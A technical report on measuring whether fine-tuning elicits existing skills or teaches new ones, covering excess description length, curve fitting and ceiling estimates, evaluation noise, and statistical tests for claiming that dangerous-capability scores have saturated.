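Accuracy curves can look much alike whether fine-tuning brings out an existing skill or teaches a new one. Donoway and colleagues propose telling the two cases apart with excess description length (EDL), which measures how much generalizable information a model takes in from its training data.

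EDL is based on the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the correct answer. If the model gives the correct answer probability p, the loss in bits is −log₂ p. A loss of 2 bits corresponds to a probability of 25%, and a loss of 0.5 bits to about 71%. For n training examples,

EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L),

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it for the first time, and L is the finished model's average loss on a held-out test. Each term is the extra cost of predicting an example before the model has learned what it will eventually learn.

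The sum of the ℓᵢ is the number of bits one person needs to send the answers to another who has the same questions and an identical copy of the starting model. The sender encodes each answer using the model's current predictions, and then both people train their copies on it. Subtracting nL removes the part that even the finished model could not predict in new examples.

Two hypothetical models each train on eight examples. Both start with a loss of 2.0 bits and finish with a test loss of 0.5 bits.

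- The losses of the fast learner are 2.0, 0.6 and then 0.5 six times. They add up to 5.6 bits. Subtracting 8 × 0.5 = 4.0 gives an EDL of 1.6 bits.
- The losses of the slow learner are 2.0, 1.9, 1.7, 1.4, 1.0, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5. They add up to 9.7 bits, so its EDL is 5.7 bits.

The two models improved by the same amount, but the slow learner took in more than three times as much information in doing so. The fast learner behaves like a model that already had the skill and only had to learn that the task required it.

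### What distinguishes the two processes

A single total is hard to interpret, so Donoway and colleagues look at how EDL per example changes with the size of the dataset. Suppose each of the two models had stopped after fewer examples, and its final test loss was the loss it would have had on the next example in the list:

| Training examples | EDL per example, fast learner | EDL per example, slow learner |
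|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 bits | 0.10 bits |
| 2 | 0.80 bits | 0.25 bits |
| 4 | 0.40 bits | 0.75 bits |
| 6 | 0.27 bits | 0.95 bits |
| 8 | 0.20 bits | 0.71 bits |

The fast learner's figure falls from the start, because the examples after the first one or two are nearly redundant. This steady fall is the claimed sign of bringing out an existing skill. The slow learner's figure rises before it falls, because each new example helps the model learn more from the others. This initial rise is the claimed sign of teaching a new skill. Donoway and colleagues offer several simplified models of how the rise might occur, including one in which the learner has to encounter many separate concepts before it can generalise. They present these models as illustrations, not as precise descriptions of neural networks.

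The slow learner eventually gains as much as the fast learner, but training on the first example lowers its loss by only 0.1 bits. A developer who stopped at this early plateau might think the model had nothing to gain.

A model learns the answer format quickly because the format is simple, and EDL per example falls during this stage even if the model lacks the underlying skill. EDL per example may rise later as the model begins to learn the skill. A developer who sees only the initial fall could wrongly conclude that fine-tuning has brought out all of the model's skill, when the model has only learned the format. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the loss on the part of the output that contains the answer, or putting all outputs into a standard form first.

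EDL also depends on the training algorithm and its settings. If the developer put all eight examples into one batch, the loss on each would be measured before the model's first update, at 2.0 bits per example. As long as repeated passes still brought the test loss down to 0.5, the EDL would be 16 − 4 = 12 bits for both models, so it would no longer distinguish them. The learning rate matters too. Many recipes start with a very small one and gradually raise it, which might make a model with a latent skill appear to learn slowly. Ideally, a developer would keep the recipe fixed and also run it on a task where they know whether training brings out an existing skill or teaches a new one.

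Another limitation of using the definition to support a plateau is that it compares each loss with the loss the run actually reached, which may be higher than the lowest loss the model could reach. If a poor training recipe causes the run to stall, EDL counts only what the model learned before that point. Donoway and colleagues list as an open question whether the trend in EDL can predict the ceiling on a capability.

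### Experiments with the bit count

*Bits That Count* (2026) applies EDL to real models and reports that bringing out an existing skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to reach a large share of a model's maximum performance. The experiments covered several model families and sizes, on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning.

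Donoway and colleagues preview more detailed results from companion experiments with models that included Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The most persuasive experiment changed whether a model already had the relevant skill. The researchers first taught the model multiplication in one notation, then measured how it learned the target task. With this earlier training, the model showed the pattern for bringing out an existing skill instead of the pattern for teaching a new one, and the information needed fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. Since the target task stayed the same, its difficulty alone can't explain the change. In another check, the researchers shuffled the labels at random, and EDL dropped to almost zero, as it should when the data contain nothing to learn.

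They also found that small adapters fell behind full fine-tuning at roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter when the model already had the skill, and at more than 1 bit per parameter when it did not. For an adapter with 100,000 parameters, that would be about 1,000 to 10,000 bits in the first case and more than 100,000 in the second. The limited-parameter curves in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* also rise early, after 10 to 100 parameters.

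These findings support the distinction experimentally in tasks such as arithmetic, where researchers can control what a model has already learned. But a hazardous laboratory task may combine facts the model has learned well, procedures it has learned only partly and practical judgement it has not learned at all, so a single fine-tuning run could bring out some parts of the skill while teaching others. An average over all the questions could hide this, and a developer would do better to plot separate curves for the main parts of the task.

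### Twenty-nine reasoning traces

As the previous section described, *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that 29 reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1 were enough to produce an early rise in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct but not in the two smaller versions.

The researchers tested whether the larger model did better simply because fine-tuning had more parameters to adjust. They trained the 32-billion-parameter model with a rank-1 LoRA adapter, which had only 0.03% as many trainable parameters, and it still improved substantially. They conclude that general reasoning may already be partly latent in larger models.

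The smaller models' validation loss did go down, meaning they became better at predicting reasoning traces they had not trained on. They may have picked up the style of R1's reasoning without becoming better at solving problems. A measure based on loss, like EDL, could count this as useful learning, so a developer has to check the result against the score on the task itself.

The poor results at 29 traces don't prove that small models can't learn to reason from such data. In *The Valley of Code Reasoning*, He, Shafique and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on increasing amounts of another model's reasoning about competitive programming problems. As the amount of data grew, scores first fell, then rose steadily and faster than log-linearly. The task was different, so it is uncertain whether the small Qwen models would follow the same path. But a developer who tested a small model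 only at the low end of that range would have seen falling scores and might have given up.

### How much the remaining points cost

The early rise has also contributed to a wider dispute about what fine-tuning does. The superficial alignment hypothesis is that a language model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style or format to use. Critics replied that scores on many tasks keep improving well beyond the first few examples.

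In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) try to settle this by measuring the length of the shortest program they can find that gets a given model to a given score. The program can contain a compressed prompt, compressed training examples or the weights of an adapter, and the model itself doesn't count towards the length. Each measured length is an upper bound on the true minimum, because a shorter program may exist.

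On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, none of the three pretrained models scored above 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the 32-billion-parameter model Olmo3 to 72.2%. Raising it another six points, to 78.4%, took about 1.2 million bits, some 275 times as much, and even the largest programs did not raise it much further. The paper suggests that saturating the task may require considerably more information.

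Their results for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, come closest to the problem a developer faces. The pretrained model's score on GSM8K levelled off at 58.4%, but only once the program had grown to about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model. By then the researchers had tried prompts, training on subsets of the data, adapters and full fine-tuning. Yet the same methods reached 82.8% with the version of SmolLM3 that had been through its makers' post-training, the much larger course of training that follows pretraining.

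Some of that gain may have come from familiarity, since SmolLM3's post-training data included the GSM8K training problems. Even so, a tester who took 58.4% as the model's limit would have underestimated it by 24 points. A determined outsider with enough data and compute might run a similar programme, and an SFT sweep that ends at 8,000 examples gives little indication of the score it would reach.

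## Fitting the curve and estimating its ceiling

A developer can estimate how an effort curve will continue by fitting a formula to the measured scores and extrapolating. Some formulas include a ceiling, the score that the curve approaches as effort grows without limit. If the fitted ceiling is below the capability threshold, the developer may argue that more training of the same kind would never bring the model up to the threshold. But the estimate depends heavily on the choice of formula and on how close the measured scores are to the ceiling.

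### Three common shapes

A power law with a ceiling has the form

S(n) = A − b n^(−c).

Here n is the effort (for example, the number of training examples), S(n) is the score, and A is the ceiling. The number b is the gap between the score and the ceiling at n = 1, and c determines how fast the gap closes. Each doubling of n multiplies the gap by 2^(−c), which removes about 29% of the remaining gap if c = 0.5 and about 16% if c = 0.25.

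A logistic curve, or sigmoid, forms an S when plotted against the logarithm of effort:

S(C) = S₀ + (A − S₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

C is the effort, S₀ is the score before training, and A is again the ceiling. C_mid is the effort at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, the model has made 80% of its gain at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid. Far beyond C_mid, the formula is almost the same as a power law with a ceiling, where c = B and b = (A − S₀) C_mid^B, so the two curves differ mainly early in training.

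Researchers often use a logistic curve for scores that cannot go above 100%. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* that several abilities which had seemed to appear suddenly in larger models followed a smooth sigmoid. However, they compared many public models of different sizes rather than one model at different stages of fine-tuning. Donoway and colleagues fitted a logistic curve against the number of trained parameters, which is closer to an effort curve.

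Steady growth per doubling is the simplest shape:

S(n) = S₁ + g log₂(n / n₁),

where S₁ is the score at some starting effort n₁ and g is the gain from each doubling. This formula has no ceiling. It must eventually fail, because it would carry the score past 100%, but it may hold over the whole range that a developer can afford to test.

### Different curves through the same scores

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100, 200, 400 and 800 examples, and the threshold is a score of 0.60. The table compares three curves that all fit the results closely: a slow power law, a fast power law and a steady-growth line. The slow curve has A = 0.70, b = 1.0 and c = 0.25. The fast curve has A = 0.582, b = 1.98 and c = 0.5. The steady-growth line gains about 4.3 points each time the number of examples doubles.

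| Examples | Slow curve | Fast curve | Steady growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.384 | 0.384 | 0.384 |
| 200 | 0.434 | 0.442 | 0.427 |
| 400 | 0.476 | 0.483 | 0.469 |
| 800 | 0.512 | 0.512 | 0.512 |
| 3,200 | 0.567 | 0.547 | 0.597 |
| 10,000 | 0.600 | 0.562 | 0.667 |

The slow and fast curves differ by less than one point at every size the developer measured, but the slow curve reaches the threshold at 10,000 examples and the fast curve never does. With steady growth, the model would cross the threshold at about 3,300 examples.

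The ceilings differ because of small differences in how quickly the gains shrink. On the slow curve, the three doublings add 5.0, 4.2 and 3.6 points, so each gain is 84% of the one before. On the fast curve they add 5.8, 4.1 and 2.9 points, so each is 71% of the one before. If the last gain was g points and each gain is r times the previous one, the remaining gains add up to g × r / (1 − r). That gives about 19 more points on the slow curve and 7 on the fast one. A one-point error in one score can shift r enough to change the estimated ceiling by many points.

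The same problem affects the invented case from earlier sections, in which the model scored 38%, 41% and 41% after training on 500, 2,000 and 8,000 examples. These scores suggest a ceiling of 41%, but the true scores could be 38%, 40% and 42%, in which case the model would be gaining one point per doubling of the training data, with no sign of a ceiling. Even at that rate, it would need 18 more doublings, or about two billion examples, to reach the 60% threshold. The data limit the gain per doubling fairly well but hardly limit the ceiling, which is another reason to argue from the gain.

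Extra runs between 100 and 800 examples would do little to separate the slow and fast curves. A run on 3,200 examples would separate them by 2.0 points, and one on 12,800 by 4.1 points. Very small runs take less compute and would also help in principle, since at 25 examples the slow curve gives 0.253 and the fast curve 0.186. But this works only if the same formula holds at that size, and it may not, because in very small runs the model may mostly be learning the answer format.

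### Forecasting long RL runs

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tested the logistic formula in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). They mostly trained an 8-billion-parameter model with RL on mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, they gave the model 1,000 held-out problems from the same collection, with 16 attempts at each, and recorded the average share of correct answers. They usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit, because scores rose quickly at first and followed the formula only later.

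The longest run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first 50,000 closely predicted the later scores. Its fitted ceiling was 0.645. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours also gave a close forecast of the scores up to 45,000. To see how much the estimates varied by chance, the researchers trained three independent copies with a smaller set-up. The fitted ceilings varied by at most 0.015, and the researchers adopted a margin of error of 0.02.

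These forecasts were easier than the extra compute suggests. With the longest run's fitted values, a B of 1.70 and a C_mid of 10,909 GPU-hours, the formula gives 93% of the model's total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000, so the fit had to predict only about 5% of the total gain. The larger model had made about 90% of its gain when its forecast began. The results are good evidence that a logistic fit works once a curve has mostly flattened, but much weaker evidence that it can find the ceiling from the steep part.

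Khatri and colleagues also encountered the two-curve problem with real data. When they fitted a power law to the same run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, the estimated ceiling was 1.0, a perfect score. Dropping the points before 5,000 GPU-hours changed the estimate to 0.74. The power law gave the right ceiling only when they fitted it to the late part of the run, for example from 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours. The sigmoid gave 0.645 whether the fit started at 1,500 or 5,000 GPU-hours, but their search allowed only ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80, so it could not have returned 1.0.

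### Ceiling and efficiency

In the logistic formula, A determines how high the score can go, while B and C_mid determine how quickly it gets there. Khatri and colleagues used this distinction to compare recipes. Several choices moved the fitted ceiling:

| Change | Fitted ceiling before | Fitted ceiling after |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Longer answers, from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens | 0.610 | 0.645 |
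| Larger batches, from 768 to 2,048 | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| A larger model | 0.610 | 0.710 |

The loss function, the formula that training is meant to minimise, also had a large effect on the ceiling. Other choices, such as how to average the loss and rescale rewards, mainly affected efficiency.

A recipe with a higher ceiling can perform worse early in training. Allowing longer answers raised C_mid from 2,542 to 11,272 GPU-hours, so the model improved more slowly before overtaking the one trained with shorter answers. A developer who compared the two recipes only in short runs would have chosen the one with the lower ceiling.

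The effect of a change also depends on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues removed one component at a time from their finished recipe, most versions had ceilings within 0.02 of each other. The more precise arithmetic, which had added 9 points in an earlier recipe, made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in this test. Some of the weaker recipes became unstable in longer runs, and the smooth curve no longer fit their scores.

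The arithmetic result matters most for a safety argument. The nine-point increase required no new data and no change to the starting model, so a fitted ceiling is specific to the recipe, just as a plateau is.

When the curve flattens also depends on the test. In runs with small batches, scores on separate benchmarks leveled off early while scores on held-out problems from the training collection kept rising. A dangerous-capability test may differ considerably from the training tasks, so a flat score on it does not show that the model has stopped learning.

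### Challenges from 2026

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested forecasts from much shorter runs. They used RL to train two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open-weight model, one on 48,000 mathematics problems and the other on those plus 5,000 programming problems. They fitted a logistic curve and steady growth to the scores up to step 200, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

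Up to step 200, the steady-growth and logistic formulas were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the mathematics-only run followed steady growth more closely. The run with added programming problems levelled off on several tests, as the logistic curve predicted, while the steady-growth forecasts were increasingly too high. A good fit at step 200 did not reliably indicate whether a run would keep improving or level off.

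The estimated ceilings were also unstable. Cheng and colleagues measured effort in GPU-hours and then refitted the same runs using training steps. The two measures differ because the model's answers grew longer during training, so later steps took more time.

| Training data | Test | Score at step 200 | Ceiling fitted to GPU-hours | Ceiling fitted to steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH500 (mathematics) | 87.4% | 100% | 100% |
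| Mathematics | LiveCodeBench (programming) | 35.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Mathematics | ACPBench (planning) | 66.1% | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| Mathematics and programming | LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.7% | 48.5% | 38.0% |
| Mathematics and programming | ACPBench (planning) | 72.1% | 76.2% | 74.0% |

In the fourth row, the model had either 12 points or one point left to gain, depending only on the unit used to measure effort. The 100% ceilings are just the highest value the fitting procedure allowed. Cheng and colleagues warn that their fitted values do not establish long-run ceilings.

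They also explain mathematically why the two shapes are so hard to tell apart. In their simplified version of RL, training gradually makes the model more likely to choose strategies that work. They prove that both formulas closely approximate the resulting curve over a short stretch, with an error that shrinks roughly with the square of the stretch's width. Both formulas should therefore fit closely over a narrow range, whether or not the score is about to level off.

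Their results don't contradict those of Khatri and colleagues, whose longest run lasted 7,400 steps and whose test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, forecasts were more reliable for mathematics than for programming and planning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also concludes that nobody can reliably identify the ceiling without training to saturation. Most of its runs covered only the early part of the curve, so it fitted a local approximation with no ceiling.

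Other work questions how widely such formulas apply. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which covers RL more generally, criticises earlier studies for not checking their forecasts and argues that scaling laws do not exist for arbitrary RL environments. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) treats the logistic equation as "a reading device rather than a universal law". It notes that a higher benchmark score may reflect a higher ceiling, faster progress towards the same ceiling or a change in the measurement.

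### Older fine-tuning laws and irregular curves

Researchers fitted curves to supervised fine-tuning before RL became common for language models. In 2021, Hernandez and colleagues used a power law in model size and fine-tuning dataset size to describe how much fine-tuning data pretraining can replace. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues proposed a joint power law for fine-tuning data and other factors, such as model size. Both groups mainly predicted loss rather than task scores, so their laws do not directly give a ceiling for scores on a dangerous-capability test.

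These formulas also assume that the curve is smooth and that more data always helps. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) checked how often these assumptions hold for standard machine-learning algorithms. Their database records error rates for models trained on increasing amounts of tabular data, with 25 repeats at each size. They called a curve irregular if more data made the model significantly worse at some point, or if the improvement did not steadily slow down.

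About 14% of the curves were irregular. In the main set of 72 datasets, about 7% of curves ended significantly worse than at some earlier point, and about 4% got worse for a while and then recovered. The share of irregular curves ranged from about 2% for some methods based on decision trees to 58% for one version of the support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. It was 28% for small neural networks, though rescaling the input data removed most of their irregularities.

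Yan and colleagues measured four times as many training sizes as the previous version of the database included. When they applied their test to the older, sparser curves, they found irregularities in only about 8%. A sweep with five or six points could easily miss a dip or a late rise.

The 14% figure doesn't apply to language models, because the database contains much simpler models trained with mostly default settings. But fine-tuning curves can be irregular too, and none of the three formulas above can fit the dip and recovery in He and colleagues' experiments on code reasoning.

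Power laws also fit irregular curves much less closely, with a typical squared error more than ten times as large for curves that did not improve steadily. This error measures how closely the formula matched the points used to fit it, not how well it predicted new ones. Yan and colleagues cite earlier studies that used fitted curves to predict which algorithm would be best, which often worked no better than picking the one that led at the last measurement.

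### Testing a fit before relying on it

A developer can test a formula by hiding part of the data from it:

1. Fit several formulas to the lower part of the effort range, and write down what each predicts for the upper part.
2. Compare the predictions with the scores from the larger runs. Report the error of every formula, along with the error from simply assuming that the score stays where it was.
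3. Refit the formulas to all the data, and report every ceiling that is compatible with the scores, not just the best one.
4. Report the range of forecasts at the amount of effort that an outsider could afford.

For step 3, the developer can try each possible ceiling, from just above the highest score to 100%. For each one, it looks for values of b and c that bring the curve within the test's margin of error at every point, and keeps the ceiling if such values exist.

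In the four-point example, suppose the model's scores lie exactly on the slow curve, and the developer hides the 3,200-example run, where the model scores 56.7%. The slow curve predicts this score exactly, the fast curve predicts a score 2.0 points too low, and steady growth predicts one 3.0 points too high. Assuming no improvement after 800 examples gives a prediction 5.5 points too low.

If each measured score could be off by one point in either direction, the ceiling could fall anywhere in a wide range. The forecasts below also allow for steady growth.

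| Largest run included in the fit | Ceilings that fit | Forecast score at 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 800 examples | 53% to 100% | 52% to 70% |
| 3,200 examples | 59% to 100% | 57% to 64% |

The larger run barely narrows the range of ceilings, but it cuts the range of forecasts from 18 points to 7. The forecast is also more useful than the ceiling for a release decision, because no outsider can put in unlimited effort. Both ranges assume that the true curve has one of the tested shapes, so they don't account for sudden jumps.

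How far the forecast extends also matters. Khatri and colleagues tested forecasts at two to three times the compute used for fitting, and Cheng and colleagues at nearly twice. If the developer expects an outsider to use ten times its own effort, neither study shows that the forecast will hold that far. In the example, even the fit that includes the 3,200-example run doesn't establish whether the model crosses 60% at 10,000 examples. Training on 10,000 examples would test this directly and would take about three times the compute of the 3,200-example run.

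## Noisy scores and the smallest gain a test can rule out

The example in the previous section assumed that each score might be off by one point. Most dangerous-capability tests are much less precise. A score can change because the testers happened to write easier tasks, because the model answers the same task differently on a second attempt, because random choices differ between training runs, or because the grader makes mistakes. On a flat stretch of the curve, any gain was too small to stand out from this noise, so the developer needs to work out how large a gain the test could have missed.

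### The standard error of a score

Suppose the tasks in a test are a random sample of all the tasks of that kind, and the model either solves each one or fails. If the true pass rate is p, a single result has a variance of p(1 − p), and the average of n independent results has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured score and the true one, is the square root:

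SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 100 tasks and a pass rate of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, or 5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 40% to 60%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks. If the developer in the invented case has 200 tasks, its score of 41% has a standard error of 3.5 points and an interval from 34% to 48%.

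The formula underestimates uncertainty when tasks are related. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the standard error for DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, tripled when he grouped questions by passage. With an increase that large, 200 questions give about as much precision as 22 independent ones. A hazardous-biology test with ten variations on each of twenty laboratory problems could be affected in the same way.

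### Different answers to the same task

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so a second attempt at a task may succeed where the first failed. Averaging several attempts per task reduces this part of the noise but not the part that comes from having few tasks. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks, two attempts per task cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds.

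Scores can vary widely between runs on very small tests. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Scores varied most on two mathematics tests of 30 and 40 problems.

Noise also affects larger tests of agents, which are models that work through many steps using tools. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models ten times in each of several set-ups on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Within a set-up, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores varied even when they set the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero. The model should then always pick the most likely token, but small numerical differences in the software still made runs diverge.

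Lowering the temperature can also hide capability. One model in that study solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. A tester who chose zero to get a smoother curve would have understated the model's solve rate by 11 percentage points.

Much of this noise may come from borderline tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the same coding agent five times on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Extra attempts are most useful on cases with mixed results.

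### Training seeds and data order

Retesting the same model can't show how much its score depends on luck in training. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. They ran the same LoRA recipe three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. Because the test items stayed the same and the model always picked the most likely token, they attribute the spread to training. This 7.7-point range was larger than every difference they had previously measured between single runs with different data or recipes.

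The weak run also left out the requested answer line on 41% of items, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two, so its low score may partly reflect poor formatting. If a developer trains only once at each dataset size and gets a weak run like this one at the largest size, the curve will appear to flatten or decline. The standard deviation across the three runs was 4.4 points, but three runs are too few to measure the noise well. The 95% interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points, and all three runs used the same model and recipe.

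Scores may vary less on other models. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in the random seed used to set their starting weights. Scores varied across seeds by about 1.1 points on a test of 164 programming problems and 0.2 points on one with 10,042 questions. These were pretraining seeds, so the figures may not apply to fine-tuning. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) reports fine-tuning seven pretrained models fourteen times each. The pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance in the outcome, and the fine-tuning seed changed the verdict only for borderline models. A developer therefore has to measure seed noise on its own model.

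Changing the seed alone may not be enough. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that how the data was split between training and testing mattered much more than the starting weights, and recommended varying as many sources of noise as possible. *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025), an effort-curve study, redrew the training examples under three seeds at every size from 50 to 5,000, across 30 tasks. A developer can do the same while keeping the subsets nested within each seed.

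Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, measured both kinds of noise for methods that improve an agent by rewriting its instructions or tools, without changing its weights. The variance of a single result is σ² + τ², where σ is the noise from testing a finished agent and τ is the variation between agents from separate runs of the method. Testing each agent more reduces only σ². They estimated that detecting a 3.4-point difference would take about 5 runs of each method on a spreadsheet test and 23 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Fine-tuning runs would have different values of σ and τ, but the same formula applies.

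### Unreliable graders

A grader that makes random mistakes shrinks every measured gain. If it rejects a share f of correct answers and accepts a share g of wrong ones, a model with a true score of p gets a measured score of (1 − f)p + g(1 − p). The measured gain is therefore the true gain multiplied by 1 − f − g. With both error rates at 10%, a 3-point gain is measured as 2.4 points.

Consistent mistakes can have a much larger effect. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from a model's output, and the model's score on a mathematics test rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. Grading can also create gains that have little to do with skill. When Zeng and colleagues repaired tests that rewarded shortcuts, such as using the one answer format the grader accepted, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. A developer should use the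 same grader along the whole curve and check a sample of its decisions by hand at both ends.

### How many tasks it takes to detect a gain

Suppose the developer wants to detect a true gain of δ between two points on the curve. It will call a gain significant if the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which gives a 5% false-alarm rate when nothing has changed. For the test to detect the gain 80% of the time (80% power), the true gain must be 0.84 standard errors above that cut-off, so δ = 2.80 × SE.

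If the developer uses a fresh set of n tasks at each point, the two variances add up to 2p(1 − p)/n. Solving for n gives

n = 2.80² × 2p(1 − p) / δ².

For a 3-point gain near a score of 50%, that is 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.0009, or about 4,360 tasks at each point.

Using the same tasks at both points reduces the number greatly, because tasks that the model solves both times, or fails both times, no longer add noise. Each task contributes +1 if the model newly solves it, −1 if it newly fails it and 0 otherwise. If a share d of the outcomes change, the variance per task is d − δ², so

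n = 2.80² × (d − δ²) / δ².

With 10% of outcomes changing, this is 7.85 × 0.0991 / 0.0009, or about 860 tasks. The saving depends on d, which the developer has to measure. The median d was 12% in Singh's collection of 1,707 comparisons between language models and compressed versions of them. Further training or random variation in long agent tasks might change a larger share of outcomes.

Few dangerous-capability tests have 860 independent tasks. With 200 shared tasks and the same 10% of changed outcomes, the developer would find no significant improvement almost three times in four, even if the model had really improved by 3 points.

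### Ruling out a gain that matters

An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out every gain larger than a margin the developer is willing to ignore. The developer sets this margin before seeing the results, then calculates an upper confidence bound on the gain and claims saturation only if the bound is below the margin. A one-sided 95% bound, 1.645 standard errors above the observed gain, is enough because only an increase would weaken the safety argument.

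Suppose the invented developer retests on 200 shared tasks, and the last doubling, from 4,000 to 8,000 examples, takes the model from 40% to 41%. The model solves eleven tasks it failed before and fails nine it had solved, so twenty outcomes change. The standard error of the gain is √((0.10 − 0.0001)/200), or 2.23 points, and the upper bound is 1 + 1.645 × 2.23, or about 4.7 points.

If an outsider could manage three more doublings and each added 4.7 points, the model's score would rise by about 14 points, from 41% to 55%, which is still below the 60% threshold. But the 41% is uncertain too, and allowing for error in both that score and the gain per doubling raises the upper bound to about 58%.

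Whether the developer can claim saturation depends on the margin it set in advance. If that margin were 10 more points over three doublings, or 3.3 per doubling, the bound of 4.7 would be too high. The test would not have shown that the curve is flat enough, even though the observed gain is far from statistically significant. An 80% chance of passing would require about 560 shared tasks if the true gain were zero and about 1,130 if it were one point per doubling.

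Training noise raises the bound further. The table assumes that the observed gain stays at 1 point, 10% of outcomes change, and the model's true score varies randomly between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Test design | Standard error of the gain | Upper bound for one doubling | Three doublings at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks, ignoring training noise | 2.2 points | 4.7 points | 14 points |
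| 200 tasks, one training run per size | 3.6 points | 6.9 points | 21 points |
| 1,000 tasks, one training run per size | 3.0 points | 5.9 points | 18 points |
| 1,000 tasks, five training runs per size | 1.6 points | 3.7 points | 11 points |

With one run per size, writing 800 more tasks helps only a little. A developer with a small test and one run per size couldn't rule out a gain of 21 points, which would be enough to cross the threshold. Multiplying the bound by three also assumes that each later doubling adds no more than the upper bound for the last one, which the data can't confirm.

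Researchers seldom apply this rule when they claim that two models perform alike. Singh audited 16 published claims that compressing a model had left its performance essentially unchanged, and found none with a numerical margin set in advance. Choosing the margin afterwards makes the test too easy to pass, because a developer can always pick one just above the bound it obtained. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats margins calculated from the data as "exclusion bounds", which show how large an effect the data rule out but not whether smaller effects are negligible. A developer that set no margin beforehand can still report its result this way.

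### When the model never succeeds

If the model fails every task, the standard-error formula gives √(0 × 1/n) = 0, as though the score were certain. The rule of three instead gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the true success rate. A model with a true success rate of p fails n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the bound. A model that fails all 60 attempts could therefore have a true success rate of 5%. At that rate, an outsider who could make 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of at least one success.

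Kirouane and Petrocheilos applied the rule to a harmless behaviour, reasoning in Greek. None of 1,000 reasoning traces from the original models was in Greek, so the rate could be at most about 0.3%.

The attempts must be independent. Ten attempts at each of six tasks make 60 attempts, but if the model tends to solve a task every time or never, the developer effectively has only six independent observations. Failing all six tasks would be compatible with the model being able to solve 39% of such tasks.

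### Picking the best of many checkpoints

The highest score among many checkpoints is partly luck, as is the highest score among many tuning runs. Suppose a run has stopped improving, all its checkpoints are equally good, and any two of them get different results on 10% of the 200 tasks. On average, the best of two checkpoints will score about 0.9 percentage points too high, the best of five 1.8, the best of ten 2.4 and the best of twenty 3.0. A plot of the best score so far would climb quickly and then level off, much like an effort curve, even though the model was not improving.

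Zeng and colleagues measured this effect with 100 sets of written instructions for a coding agent. The estimated success rate from using the best set for each task rose from 49.2% with one set to 61.8% with all 100. Most of that rise would have appeared even if the sets had been equally good, and real differences between them accounted for only about 3 points.

A score that is too high can hide a gain if the developer selects more heavily at one end of the curve, even though overestimating capability may seem cautious in a safety test. For example, taking the best of ten checkpoints at 4,000 examples but only the final checkpoint at 8,000 would hide a real gain of 2.4 points. The developer should therefore apply the same selection rule at every dataset size, again using the validation set.

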